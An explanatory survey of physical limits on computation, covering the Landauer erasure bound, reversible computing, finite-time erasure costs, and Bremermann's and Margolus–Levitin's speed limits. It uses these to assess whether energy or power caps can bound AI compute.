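# Physical limits linking energy, time and computation

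## Energy, heat and what counts as a computing step

The physical limits of computation are bounds that the laws of physics place on every machine that processes information. Researchers have studied them since the 1950s, at first to learn how far computers could improve. These limits also bear on whether someone can restrict how much a machine computes by restricting the energy it uses.

If a particular chip uses a fixed amount of energy per calculation, its energy supply limits how many calculations it can do. It is much less obvious that such a limit holds for all machines, including ones nobody has built yet, but some recent writers on AI assume that it does. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) list power caps among the controls that offer "provable guarantees" against runaway growth in AI capability. They reason that erasing a bit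 releases a minimum amount of heat, so a facility with limited power can erase only so many bits per second. They then assume that each erased bit can add at most a fixed amount of capability, and multiply the two limits to get a maximum rate of capability growth. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) likewise derives a "hard limit on the rate of information processing" from an agent's maximum power budget.

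Both arguments work only if computing produces heat. But the minimum heat applies to erasing information, and a machine can in principle compute without erasing anything along the way. So the answer depends on which energy one measures and what one counts as a step.

### Joules, watts and kT

A joule is a unit of energy, roughly what it takes to lift a small apple by one metre. A watt is one joule per second, so watts measure how fast a machine uses energy and joules measure the total. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, according to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), which comes to about 1.7 million joules a day.

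A bit is a unit of information with two possible values, 0 and 1, so m bits have 2^m possible settings. Entropy also comes from counting possible states. The molecules in a litre of air could be in any of an enormous number W of microscopic arrangements that all look the same from outside. The entropy of the air is S = k ln W, where ln is the natural logarithm and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.380649 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, uses this formula to convert between information and entropy. A bit that could equally well be 0 or 1 doubles the number of possible states, so it accounts for k ln 2 of entropy.

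Temperature links entropy to energy. When heat Q flows into surroundings at absolute temperature T, it raises their entropy by Q/T. To push k ln 2 of entropy into the surroundings, a machine must therefore release heat of kT ln 2. At 300 K, a warm room, the numbers are:

- kT = 1.380649 × 10^-23 × 300 ≈ 4.1 × 10^-21 joules
- kT ln 2 ≈ 0.693 × 4.1 × 10^-21 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules

The lower figure, kT ln 2, is the Landauer bound, the minimum heat that a machine releases when it erases one random bit. The higher one, kT, is the scale of thermal fluctuations, and a signal much weaker than that would be lost in noise. The two are easy to confuse. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives 4 × 10^-21 joules for kT ln 2 at 300 K, but that is the value of kT. The error is harmless there because the paper only needs an order of magnitude.

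### Steps that lose information

The Landauer bound applies to erasing, which is one kind of logically irreversible step. Landauer introduced this term in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, a 1961 paper from IBM, for any step whose input cannot always be worked out from its result. The AND gate, one of the basic parts of a computer, is an example. It returns 1 only when both input bits are 1, so a result of 0 could come from any of three inputs.

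| First input | Second input | AND output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When an AND gate outputs 1, both inputs must have been 1, but when it outputs 0, the inputs could have been any of the other three pairs. If the four input pairs are equally likely, the inputs carry two bits of information. The output is 0 three times out of four, so it carries only about 0.81 bits, and the other 1.19 are lost.

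NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Applying it again recovers the input, so the gate loses no information. Some two-bit gates also lose no information. *Eclectic Notes on Uncertainty, Information, and Classical Dynamics* (2024) gives the example of controlled-NOT, which flips the second bit when the first is 1 and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so four different inputs lead to four different outputs. ERASE sets a bit to 0 whatever it was before, so it loses the whole bit.

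A program can also lose information through its control flow, without a lossy gate. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, describes a program that branches into two routines and then returns to the same instruction from either one. After it returns, its state no longer records which routine it ran. Bennett counts this merging of paths as logically irreversible, just like deleting a bit.

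In thermodynamics, "irreversible" has a different meaning, namely that the total entropy of the machine and its surroundings has increased. Erasing a random bit need not increase it. The bit's entropy falls by k ln 2 and the entropy of the surroundings rises by k ln 2, so the total can stay the same even though the machine gives off heat. *The (absence of a) relationship between thermodynamic and logical reversibility* describes an operation that first erases a bit and then runs the physical process of erasure backwards, which leaves the bit random. The old value is lost, but the heat released in the first half is absorbed again in the second. A logically irreversible step therefore need not heat its surroundings unless it causes a net drop in the entropy of the part of the machine that holds the data. A logically reversible machine can still waste plenty of energy, as Vitányi points out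 in *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing*, and overlooking this is probably the more common mistake. Logical reversibility removes the Landauer minimum but not the losses from friction and electrical resistance.

### Energy spent and energy held

The energy present in a one-kilogram pendulum raised ten centimetres above its resting height is about one joule. As the pendulum swings, this energy changes from potential to kinetic and back. Air resistance and friction at the pivot turn a little of it into heat with each swing, say a hundredth of a joule. A clockwork that keeps the pendulum going has to replace only this dissipated energy.

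A capacitor stores electric charge and holds ½CV² joules of energy, where C is its capacitance and V is the voltage across it. Every wire on a chip acts as a small capacitor, which the circuit charges to represent a 1 and discharges to represent a 0. Ho and colleagues put the capacitance of on-chip wiring at about 2 picofarads per centimetre. At 0.65 volts, a supply voltage they use elsewhere in the paper, one millimetre of wire holds about 4 × 10^-14 joules, or ten million times kT. Ordinary chips turn most of this energy into heat because they discharge the wire quickly. An adiabatic circuit changes its voltages gradually and can, in principle, recover most of it.

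Landauer had already used a thought experiment to distinguish the energy an operation needs from the energy it dissipates. A particle sits in one of two valleys with a hill between them, and its position stores a bit. If we know that the particle is in the left valley and want it in the right one, we can push it up the hill and brake it on the way down. Braking recovers the energy supplied by the push, so the crossing dissipates none. This fails when we don't know where the particle started, because without friction no single sequence of pushes can bring it to rest in the right valley from both starting positions. The heat produced therefore depends on the information lost, not on the height of the hill alone. Lloyd describes the case without dissipation as a gate that can "borrow" energy from a battery and return it after the operation.

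The erasure bound concerns dissipated energy, while the speed bound, which limits how fast a physical system can move from one distinct state to another, concerns the energy present in the system. The two bounds have different units. Dissipating one joule as heat into surroundings at 300 K allows at most about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. One joule present in a machine allows at most about 3 × 10^33 operations per second for as long as it stays there, according to a theorem Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*. The theorem does not involve heat; its energy is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level.

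When a computer is running steadily, the energy recorded by its electricity meter equals the heat it gives off, apart from small amounts that leave as light or signals. A limit on metered energy is therefore a limit on dissipation. It barely limits the energy present in the machine, which a computer could take in once at the start and keep. Ordinary chips turn most of their signal energy into heat at every switch, so the difference between energy present and energy dissipated is hard to notice, and "energy used" looks like a natural measure of computing done.

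### What counts as an operation

AI researchers usually count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or an addition, on numbers in a format similar to scientific notation. FLOP/s means FLOP per second. The precision of the numbers matters, because multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes far more circuitry than multiplying two 4-bit numbers.

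A single FLOP involves many bit operations. Ho and colleagues estimate how many from the smallest useful case, a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers. It has 16 AND gates and 12 small adding circuits, which use 368 transistors in total. They reduce this to 300 because designing the circuit as a whole can save some transistors. Only about a tenth of the transistors on a practical chip switch at any one step, so the minimum is roughly 30 switches per operation. Real processors also need logic to control the multiplier, so Ho and colleagues estimate 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit FLOP for an optimal chip.

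Current hardware is further from the floor. Nvidia's H100, a processor for AI data centres, has 80 billion transistors, a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times a second and a peak rate of 989 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second. Dividing the transistors among the operations that finish in each tick gives about 148,000 transistors per FLOP. This overstates the number the arithmetic uses, since the chip also handles other number formats and many of its transistors are idle in any given tick. Ho and colleagues guess that 16-bit arithmetic accounts for at least a third of the circuitry. Moving data also uses energy. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) puts the share of energy that conventional chips dissipate in wires and signal-boosting repeaters at 30 to 60%.

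So the word "operation" has at least three meanings in this subject.

| Where the word appears | One operation | The energy that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer bound | Erasing one random bit | Dissipated |
| Speed bound | Moving to an orthogonal state, one that a measurement can tell apart from the old state with certainty | Present |
| AI hardware and policy | One FLOP at a stated precision | Dissipated, in an amount that depends on the chip |

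Mixing up the rows produces errors of many orders of magnitude. The Landauer bound allows 3.5 × 10^20 erasures per joule at 300 K. If each FLOP takes 30 to 3,000 switches, and each switch dissipates exactly the Landauer minimum, this corresponds to roughly 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP per joule, not 3.5 × 10^20. The speed bound also depends on what counts as a step. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* (Beenakker, 2007) gives a maximum rate twice as high as the one above, because a system can flip back and forth between two states twice as fast as it can run through a long sequence of new ones.

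### Energy caps, power caps and compute caps

An energy cap limits the total joules a system may consume. A power cap limits its joules per second but does not, on its own, limit the total. A data centre held to one megawatt may use 86 billion joules in a day and 365 times as many in a year. A compute cap limits the number of operations a system may perform, either in total or per unit of time, regardless of how much energy they take.

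Proposals for restraining AI have tended to rely on compute caps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. It uses electricity only as one of several clues for finding undeclared chips. Aguirre, in *How to not build AGI*, suggests a cap of 10^27 FLOP on total computation and 10^20 FLOP/s on its rate, but calls total computation a "very imperfect" proxy for what a system can do. Such caps also need accounting rules. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, the technical supplement to Aguirre's proposal, counts a larger model's training compute toward that of any small model that learned from its outputs.

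Multiplying an energy cap by energy efficiency, the number of FLOP per joule, gives a compute cap. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 10^12 joules, or about 280 megawatt-hours, and a rate of 10^20 FLOP/s takes 100 megawatts. If the hardware becomes ten times more efficient, the same energy cap allows ten times the computation. The efficiency of graphics processors has doubled about every 2.7 years, according to a figure that Ho and colleagues cite. At that pace, a fixed energy cap would allow about thirteen times as much computation after a decade. An energy cap can therefore serve as a permanent compute cap only if efficiency cannot rise above a known limit.

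### What each kind of evidence can establish

Evidence about such a ceiling takes several forms, which support different conclusions. A theorem such as that of Margolus and Levitin covers every machine that meets its premises, but the limit it sets may be far above anything people can build; Lloyd warns that there is no guarantee of ever attaining the limits he derives. An estimate of what some class of machine could achieve is only as good as its inputs, one of which, in the work of Ho and colleagues, spans a factor of a hundred. A laboratory test can show whether a real device obeys the theory, and *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* credits a 2012 experiment with confirming Landauer's principle. Such a test cannot show that billions of these devices would work together at useful speed. A measurement on a working chip includes the wires, leakage and control logic that theory leaves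 out, but it shows only what engineers have already achieved, so it gives a lower bound on the efficiency that is possible. Such measurements are also hard to compare unless everyone draws the boundary of the system in the same place, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* insists they must. The boundary determines, for instance, whether the cooling plant counts.

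## Theory: the minimum heat of erasing a bit

In 1949 John von Neumann suggested that every logical operation must turn at least kT of energy into heat (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025, *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*). Since a signal has to stand out from thermal noise, it seemed natural that each step should need about that much energy. Landauer (1994), in *Zig Zag Path to Understanding*, recalled that people went on to claim, in "casual blackboard discussions", that each step must also dissipate the energy. Landauer's 1961 paper narrowed the claim to steps that discard information. A billion NOT operations at 300 K would release at least 4 × 10^-12 joules under von Neumann's rule, but Landauer's sets no minimum for them because NOT discards no information.

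### Resetting a particle in a double well

Landauer's thought experiment with a particle and two valleys also gives the size of the bound. The left valley, or well, stands for 0 and the right one for 1, and the hill between them is the barrier. To reset the bit, a machine must use a single procedure that leaves the particle in the right well, whichever well it started in.

A frictionless procedure cannot bring the particle to rest on the right from both starting positions. Landauer explained why by imagining the motion in reverse. The laws of mechanics work equally well backwards in time, so the reversed procedure would have to take one starting position to two different outcomes, which deterministic laws do not allow. Resetting the particle therefore has to involve its surroundings.

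Suppose that the surroundings are at temperature T and that the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The following procedure resets it:

1. Lower the barrier until thermal motion carries the particle back and forth between the wells. If the barrier is narrow, the particle is hardly ever on top of it, so this takes almost no work.
2. Slowly raise the floor of the left well, from its original height to an energy E many times larger than kT.
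3. Raise the barrier again, which traps the particle on the right.
4. Lower the left floor to its original height. The well is empty, so this neither takes nor returns energy.

All the work happens in step 2. In thermal equilibrium, the chance of finding a particle in a state is proportional to e^(−energy/kT). When the left floor is at height E, the particle is therefore on it with probability

p(E) = 1 / (1 + e^(E/kT)).

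Raising the floor a little further, by dE, takes work dE if the particle is on it and nothing otherwise. The average work is p(E) dE, and adding it up over the whole rise gives

W = ∫ p(E) dE, from E = 0 to infinity, = kT ln 2.

The particle has the same average energy at the end as at the start, so all of this work has become heat in the surroundings.

Landauer reached the same number from entropy alone. Total entropy cannot fall, so when the bit loses k ln 2 of entropy, the surroundings must gain at least that much by absorbing at least kT ln 2 of heat. This argument covers every possible procedure, but Landauer warned that it gave "no guarantee that this minimum is in fact achievable". The four steps above show that a slow enough procedure can come as close to the minimum as one likes.

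The process also works in reverse. A row of reset bits is orderly, and Landauer compared it to magnetic atoms that all point the same way. As such atoms become disordered, they absorb heat from the material around them, and physicists use this effect to reach very low temperatures.

A gigabyte holds 8 billion bits, so at 2.87 × 10^-21 joules each, erasing a gigabyte of random data at 300 K must release at least 2.3 × 10^-11 joules of heat. Charging half a metre of on-chip wire to 0.65 volts takes about the same amount of energy.

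### Bits that are not random

A bit that is usually 1 has less entropy to lose. If it is 0 with probability p, its information content in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

and the minimum heat for resetting it is kT ln 2 × H. For a bit that is 0 one time in ten, H is 0.47 and the minimum at 300 K is 1.35 × 10^-21 joules, a little under half the usual figure.

The machine can reach this lower minimum only if its procedure matches the odds. In the double well, it must raise the left floor by kT ln 9 before it lowers the barrier, so that thermal motion keeps the particle on the right nine times out of ten, as in the data. Raising the floor takes 0.22 kT of work on average and the rest of the procedure takes 0.11 kT, for the required total of 0.33 kT. The ordinary procedure would still take the full kT ln 2, because lowering the barrier between level wells makes both values of the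 bit equally likely and so discards what the designer knew about it.

In *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing*, DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues state the general rule that an operation must release heat of at least kT ln 2 times the drop in H, the entropy in bits, from its inputs to its outputs. They use it to correct an example in Landauer's 1961 paper, a three-bit machine built around an AND gate. Landauer gave the machine's minimum heat as 1.18 kT, but the correct value is 0.824 kT. This corresponds to a loss of 1.19 bits, so he may have mixed up the units.

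They also apply the rule to an artificial synapse, a memory cell that changes only when it receives something new. If the cell receives a writing signal in 1% of steps, and the signal differs from the stored value in 1% of those cases, the minimum is about 0.0006 kT per step, less than a thousandth of kT ln 2. "kT ln 2 per operation" is therefore a poor summary of the bound, even for machines that do erase.

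Whether data counts as random also depends on what else the machine has stored. If it holds two copies of a file that are known to match, it can subtract one from the other, which clears one copy without losing information. Bennett points out that erasing the copy in the ordinary way, without using the match, wastes energy. He compares this to letting a gas expand freely and then doing work to compress it again.

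### Cooling the computer

Cooling a computer does not get around the bound, even though the bound is proportional to temperature. In a chip at 4 K, erasing a random bit need release only 3.8 × 10^-23 joules of heat, a 75th of the minimum at 300 K, but a refrigerator must carry this heat out to the room to keep the chip cold.

Let Q be the heat that the refrigerator removes from the chip at temperature T_c, and let T_h be the temperature of the room. Removing Q takes entropy Q/T_c out of the chip. The room must gain at least that much entropy, so it must receive heat of at least Q × T_h/T_c. The difference between the heat delivered and the heat removed is the work that the refrigerator needs:

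W ≥ Q (T_h/T_c − 1).

With Q = kT_c ln 2, the erasure and the refrigerator together use at least

kT_c ln 2 + kT_c ln 2 × (T_h/T_c − 1) = kT_h ln 2.

With an ideal refrigerator, the total energy needed to erase a bit doesn't depend on the chip's temperature. At 4 K, the refrigerator uses 74 times as much energy as the erasure, and the total is still 2.87 × 10^-21 joules. Real refrigerators use more. Cooling may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as lower leakage, in a chip that runs far above the Landauer minimum.

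The minimum is lower for a machine in naturally cold surroundings. In deep space, at about 2.7 K, it would be roughly 110 times lower than in a warm room. On Earth, anyone using the bound to limit computation has to meter the cooling plant as well as the chips.

### Speed

The calculation of kT ln 2 assumed that the left floor rises slowly. If it rises quickly, the particle has less time to get out of the way, so the machine lifts it more often and does more work. For erasures that stay close to equilibrium, the work is

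W(τ) = kT ln 2 + a/τ,

where τ is the duration and a is a constant that depends on the device. Halving the time doubles the extra cost. *Finite-time Landauer principle* (2020) derives lower and upper bounds on the extra work for the best possible procedure. Both are proportional to the variance of the particle's initial position, so moving the wells twice as far apart roughly quadruples the cost of speed. *Thermodynamics of Speed and Efficiency with Quantum Feedback* (2026) extends this kind of bound to machines that measure the bit during the reset and adjust what they do.

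*Fundamental energy cost of finite-time computing* (Konopik, Korten and colleagues, 2021) works out how the extra term affects a whole computer. Suppose a problem takes N erasures and must be solved in a fixed time t. A serial machine, which does one thing after another, has only t/N for each erasure, so each dissipates kT ln 2 + aN/t. A parallel machine with N processors can spend the whole time t on each erasure, so each dissipates only kT ln 2 + a/t. Once the speed term dominates, a hundred times the energy lets the serial machine do only ten times as many operations in the same time, while the parallel machine can do a hundred times as many.

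They estimate that a is about 10^-20 joule-seconds for the Intel Xeon Phi, a 60-core processor, by attributing all the energy it uses for computing to speed. With that value, the results for a trillion erasures in one second are as follows.

| Machine | Average heat per erasure | Total heat |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | 10^-8 J | 10,000 J |
| A trillion processors, 1% of the work strictly serial | 10^-12 J | 1 J |
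| A trillion processors, all the work in parallel | 1.3 × 10^-20 J | 1.3 × 10^-8 J |

The top row applies the formula to erasures much faster than the slow ones it describes, so only the scaling is reliable. The middle row is more realistic, since few programs can run entirely in parallel. In that row, a serial share of 1% multiplies the heat by nearly a hundred million.

Physics may allow much smaller values of a. The lowest measured value Konopik and colleagues know of is 1.1 × 10^-29 joule-seconds, for magnetic molecules at about 1 K. They suggest that the lowest possible value is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, though they know of no proposed device that would reach it. Erasure may also have a minimum time. In *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling*, Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet (2022) study a bit stored as the presence or absence of a single particle, such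 as an electron. Their result suggests that erasure cannot take much less than ħ/kT, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. At 300 K this is about 2.5 × 10^-14 seconds.

In practice, erasing a bit more slowly can produce more heat. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) cites measurements on real memory cells in which the heat grew in proportion to the duration. This is probably because these cells draw current even while they are only holding a bit. Landauer had already distinguished this type of device in 1961. If holding the bit takes power P, the total heat becomes kT ln 2 + a/τ + Pτ. This is smallest when τ = √(a/P), so erasing more slowly than that wastes energy.

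### Reliability

A stored bit also has to stay put. Thermal motion keeps pushing the particle against the barrier, and now and then a push carries it over. In Landauer's model this happens at a rate of ν e^(−U/kT), where U is the height of the barrier and ν is roughly how often the particle tries. The chance that the bit flips within a time t is then about νt e^(−U/kT), as long as it is small. Setting this chance equal to a tolerable error ε gives the barrier the bit needs:

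U = kT ln(νt/ε).

Suppose the owner of a gigabyte of memory at 300 K accepts a 1% chance of losing even one bit in ten years. With 8 billion bits, ε is about 1.2 × 10^-12 for each. Ten years is 3.2 × 10^8 seconds, and a trillion tries per second is a reasonable guess for ν. The barrier then has to be about 75 kT high, or 3.1 × 10^-19 joules, more than a hundred times the Landauer bound. The height depends only logarithmically on ν and ε, so the guesses hardly affect it, and making the accepted chance of loss a thousand times smaller adds only 7 kT.

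Neither the barrier height nor the height of the rising floor in the reset procedure counts as dissipated energy. For the particle to end up in the wrong well less than once in 10^15 resets, the left floor must rise to about 35 kT. If it rises slowly, the average work is still only kT ln 2, because the particle nearly always leaves while the floor is low. If the floor jumps to 35 kT, it lifts the particle with it half the time, and the combination of speed and reliability raises the average work to 17.5 kT, about 25 times the minimum.

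Correcting errors also takes energy, because the machine has to discard its record of the errors. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that errors add about ε ln(1/ε) of entropy to a bit per step, in units of k, where ε is the error rate per step. For an error rate of 10^-15, removing this entropy takes about 3.5 × 10^-14 kT per step. This is tiny, but it applies even to a machine that erases nothing else.

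### Is the principle circular?

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a being, now called Maxwell's demon, that watches individual molecules and sorts the fast ones from the slow ones. The demon would lower the entropy of a gas without doing any work, breaking the second law of thermodynamics, the rule that total entropy never falls. Bennett argued that the demon cannot break this law because it must eventually erase its record of the molecules, and erasing it releases enough heat to offset the drop in the gas's entropy.

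Earman and Norton (1999), in *EXORCIST XIV*, replied that Landauer's principle is either a restatement of the second law or unproved. If the demon and the gas together already obey the second law, they argued, the demon fails for that reason, and a principle about information adds nothing. They summed up one such argument as "If the Second Law holds, then the Second Law holds!" If the demon and the gas do not obey the second law, Landauer's principle needs independent support, and Earman and Norton found none in the literature.

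In a reply first published in 2003, Bennett largely accepted the objection that Landauer's principle restates the second law, agreeing that it is in a sense a consequence of that law. He defended the principle as a way to correct the old belief that every measurement, copy or logic step must dissipate about kT of energy. His concession matters little for the limits of computers, because a bound that follows from the second law is as reliable as the law itself. The circularity is a problem only when the principle is used to defend the second law against Maxwell's demon.

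It still has to follow, though. Short, Ladyman and colleagues (2005), in *The Connection between Logical and Thermodynamical Irreversibility*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2007, set out to prove that it does. They take any device that turns two different inputs into the same output and build a cycle around it. In the simplest case the cycle runs like this:

1. A box in surroundings at temperature T holds a single gas molecule. A partition slides in and traps the molecule on the left or the right, with equal chances.
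2. A mechanism puts the device into one of its two input states, depending on which side the molecule is on.
3. Using this record, the machine lets the molecule push a piston back across the empty half. The gas absorbs kT ln 2 of heat from the surroundings and does the same amount of work.
4. The device performs its operation, which leaves it in the same output state either way, and the cycle can start again.

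If step 4 released less than kT ln 2 on average, the whole cycle would turn heat from a single source into work and change nothing else. Lord Kelvin's version of the second law forbids this. The limit applies only to the average, so resetting a 0 can release less than kT ln 2 if resetting a 1 releases more.

The proof's weak point is its assumption that step 2 can happen without any loss. Norton denies this, because he thinks thermal fluctuations disrupt every molecular-scale process unless the machine uses extra energy to suppress them. If step 2 also dissipates energy, the cycle shows only that the steps together obey the second law, not that the erasure alone must release kT ln 2. Ladyman has answered Norton's criticisms in *Landauer Defended*, and a later proof does not use the cycle.

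### A proof from mechanics

Reeb and Wolf (2013), in *An improved Landauer Principle with finite-size corrections*, start from quantum mechanics and do not assume the second law. They divide the system into a memory and a reservoir, the surroundings that absorb the heat. Besides this division, they need three assumptions, and they argue that the bound can fail if any one of them is dropped.

| Assumption | What could happen without it |
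|---|---|
| The reservoir starts in thermal equilibrium at temperature T | The machine could use an orderly reservoir as a kind of fuel |
| The memory and the reservoir start out uncorrelated | A reservoir that already held a copy of the data could reset the memory without heat |
| The two evolve together by reversible laws, and nothing else takes part | Entropy could escape into something that nobody is counting |

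The proof is short. Reversible laws keep the joint entropy of memory and reservoir constant. At the start the two are uncorrelated, so the joint entropy is simply the sum of their separate entropies. By the end they may be correlated, in which case the separate entropies add up to more than the joint entropy, by an amount I. So if the memory's entropy falls by ΔS, the reservoir's must rise by ΔS + I. A reservoir that starts in equilibrium and takes up heat Q gains entropy of Q/kT − D, where D measures how far the process has pushed it out of equilibrium. Combining the two, with entropy in units of k,

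Q/kT = ΔS + I + D.

Neither I nor D can be negative, so Q is at least kT ΔS. For a random bit, ΔS is ln 2, so Q is at least kT ln 2, which is the Landauer bound.

Reeb and Wolf also show that no process that changes the memory's entropy meets the bound exactly, although a process can come arbitrarily close with a large enough reservoir. Their formula gives a minimum for one bit about 35% above kT ln 2 when the reservoir is a single two-state particle. The excess is at least 2.7% with ten such particles and negligible with a reservoir the size of a room. A reservoir with a finite range of energies also cannot reset a random bit perfectly, so kT ln 2 is strictly the minimum heat for an ideal erasure, which real machines can only approach.

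Norton (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, still rejects the principle, partly because of the probabilities it uses. In a warm gas, the probability of a state reflects how often a molecule wanders into it. A stored bit does not wander, and its probabilities express only our uncertainty about which value it holds. Norton therefore denies that the information formula measures thermodynamic entropy. He derives his own minimum for the average entropy that an erasure creates:

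−k (p₀ ln f₀ + p₁ ln f₁).

Here p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of the stored values, and f₀ and f₁ are the fractions of time the device would spend in each state with the barrier down. Norton points out that this equals the information formula only if f₀ = p₀ and f₁ = p₁.

That is correct, but by a standard inequality his expression is never smaller than the information formula, so the formula still holds as a minimum. Short and colleagues had already described a procedure in 2005 that resets a biased bit while creating less than k ln 2 of entropy, although he writes that nobody has offered one. Their machine first squeezes the right half of the box down to a fraction v of its volume, then removes the partition and compresses the gas into the left half. This creates k ln(1 + v) of entropy if the molecule started on the left and k ln(1 + 1/v) if it started on the right. For a molecule that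 starts on the left nine times out of ten, v = 1/9 gives an average of 0.33k, which equals the minimum given by the information formula.

Reeb and Wolf's proof also does not depend on what kind of entropy a stored bit has. Their Q is the average increase in the reservoir's energy, which an experimenter could in principle measure, and the inequality holds regardless of what the quantity on the other side is called.

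Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "irreversible" means. Short and colleagues follow one starting value at a time, so for them resetting a bit always increases total entropy. Bennett also counts the randomness of the data, so for him a slow reset of a random bit need not increase it. Both get the same amount of heat. *Thermodynamical versus logical irreversibility* (2023) offers a counterexample in which a device erases a bit by a process that becomes reversible in the limit of slow operation. But the reset in the double well also becomes reversible in that limit, and it still releases kT ln 2 of heat.

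The assumptions in the table leave one real way to avoid the heat. Bennett notes that entropy can leave a computer in forms other than heat, for example by disordering something in its surroundings. A machine with a blank terabyte of memory can use it this way, swapping in 8 trillion random bits and getting 8 trillion blank ones back, with no minimum heat. The terabyte is then full, and clearing it for reuse releases all the heat that the machine had avoided.

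## Theory: how energy limits the speed of computing

The Landauer bound concerns heat, and a machine that erases nothing could run at any speed without violating it. Quantum mechanics does limit speed, because a system needs energy to change quickly. Physicists can prove this limit on changes of physical state in a few lines. Applying it to computing requires further assumptions, which many authors have made without examining.

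### Bremermann's limit

Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, conjectured that no system, living or artificial, can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass. The mass includes the power supply, and "processing" a bit means sending it through a channel inside the machine, for instance from the memory to the arithmetic unit. The argument has four steps:

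1. A machine has to store information in something physical, such as energy levels. Suppose it can put energy of up to E_max into them and can measure energy to within ΔE. A single part with a thousand distinguishable levels stores only about ten bits. If the machine splits the same energy among a thousand parts, each either empty or holding ΔE, it stores a thousand bits. The most it can store is therefore about E_max/ΔE bits.
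2. A machine of mass m has at most the energy E = mc², where c is the speed of light.
3. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, as Bremermann read it, means that measuring an energy to within ΔE takes a time Δt of at least h/ΔE, where h is Planck's constant.
4. In a time Δt, the machine can therefore read at most E_max Δt/h bits, or mc²/h bits per second.

Dividing c² = 8.99 × 10^16 by h = 6.63 × 10^-34 gives about 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram, a value now called Bremermann's limit. Bremermann's own figure is higher because he rounded up.

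Bremermann multiplied this rate by the mass of the Earth and an age of up to ten billion years. He concluded that a computer the size of the Earth could not have processed more than about 10^93 bits in that time. With the unrounded rate and an age of 4.5 billion years, the total is about 10^92.

Bremermann wanted to show that faster computers would not make it practical to solve problems by trying every possibility. He cites an estimate that chess has about 10^120 possible sequences of moves, and a grid of 100 by 100 black or white squares has about 10^3000 possible patterns. Another example, a function of 300 binary variables, is less hopeless than he suggests. It has about 2 × 10^90 possible inputs, and at one bit per input, an Earth-sized computer running at c²/h would check them all in about 80 million years.

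### What the uncertainty relation limits

Critics attacked the third step. As Lloyd explains, the physicists Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm refuted the idea that measuring energy to an accuracy ΔE must take a time of about h/ΔE. The correct relation gives the minimum time that a system with energy spread ΔE needs to change by itself into a state that a measurement can reliably distinguish from the old one.

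Bekenstein and Schiffer (1990), in *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information*, call the other reading the "popular" version and point out that it is not a theorem. A signal of limited duration can have arbitrarily small energy if the receiver knows when to expect it, because silence at the expected moment also carries information. The popular version would seem to forbid such signals.

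The first step also has a problem, which Lloyd lists among the published criticisms. Counting energy levels can miss some of what a machine can store, because different states can have the same energy. In Landauer's memory, for example, a particle has the same energy in the left well as in the right.

Bremermann later tried another derivation, which treated energy uncertainty as noise in Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a communication channel. Critics objected that Shannon's formula is classical and that the link between noise and uncertainty was unclear. Bekenstein and Schiffer instead counted the quantum states available to a signal. They found that a signal of energy no greater than E in a single channel can carry at most E/h bits per second, the same formula Bremermann gave in 1962. This partly supports his limit for communication, but their review left out computing because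 they thought its relation to communication was not well enough understood.

### How quickly a quantum state can change

An isolated quantum system has energy levels E₀, E₁, E₂ and so on. In general, its state is a superposition, a combination of several levels. Each level n has a weight p_n, the probability that an energy measurement would give E_n. These weights stay fixed, but each level also has a phase, an angle that turns through a full circle E_n/h times per second.

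To compare the state at time t with the starting state, draw an arrow of length p_n for each level, pointing in the direction of its clock hand, and add the arrows together:

S(t) = Σ p_n e^(−2πi E_n t/h).

At the start, all the arrows point the same way and S = 1. When they cancel completely, S = 0 and the state is orthogonal to its initial state. A state with only one energy level never becomes orthogonal to its initial state, because a single arrow cannot cancel itself.

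In 1945 Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm found a minimum for the time τ that this takes:

τ ≥ h/4ΔE,

where ΔE is the standard deviation of the energy. A system whose levels are close together changes slowly, since the hands take a long time to drift apart.

The Mandelstam–Tamm bound alone does not limit how fast a system with a given average energy can change. Suppose a system has zero energy with a probability of 99.99% and 10,000 units of energy with a probability of 0.01%. Its average energy is one unit, but its spread is about 100. The bound would allow it to change a hundred times faster than a system with a spread of one unit, but it never reaches an orthogonal state, because an arrow of length 0.0001 cannot cancel one of length 0.9999.

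### The Margolus–Levitin bound

The theorem of Margolus and Levitin fills this gap with a bound that depends on the average energy E, measured from the lowest level:

τ ≥ h/4E.

The proof uses one inequality, which holds for every x ≥ 0:

cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x).

To check the inequality, let f(x) be the left side minus the right side. f is zero at x = 0 and x = π, and between them it rises and then falls, so it never drops below zero there. It rises from π to 2π, and each increase of 2π in x adds 4 to f.

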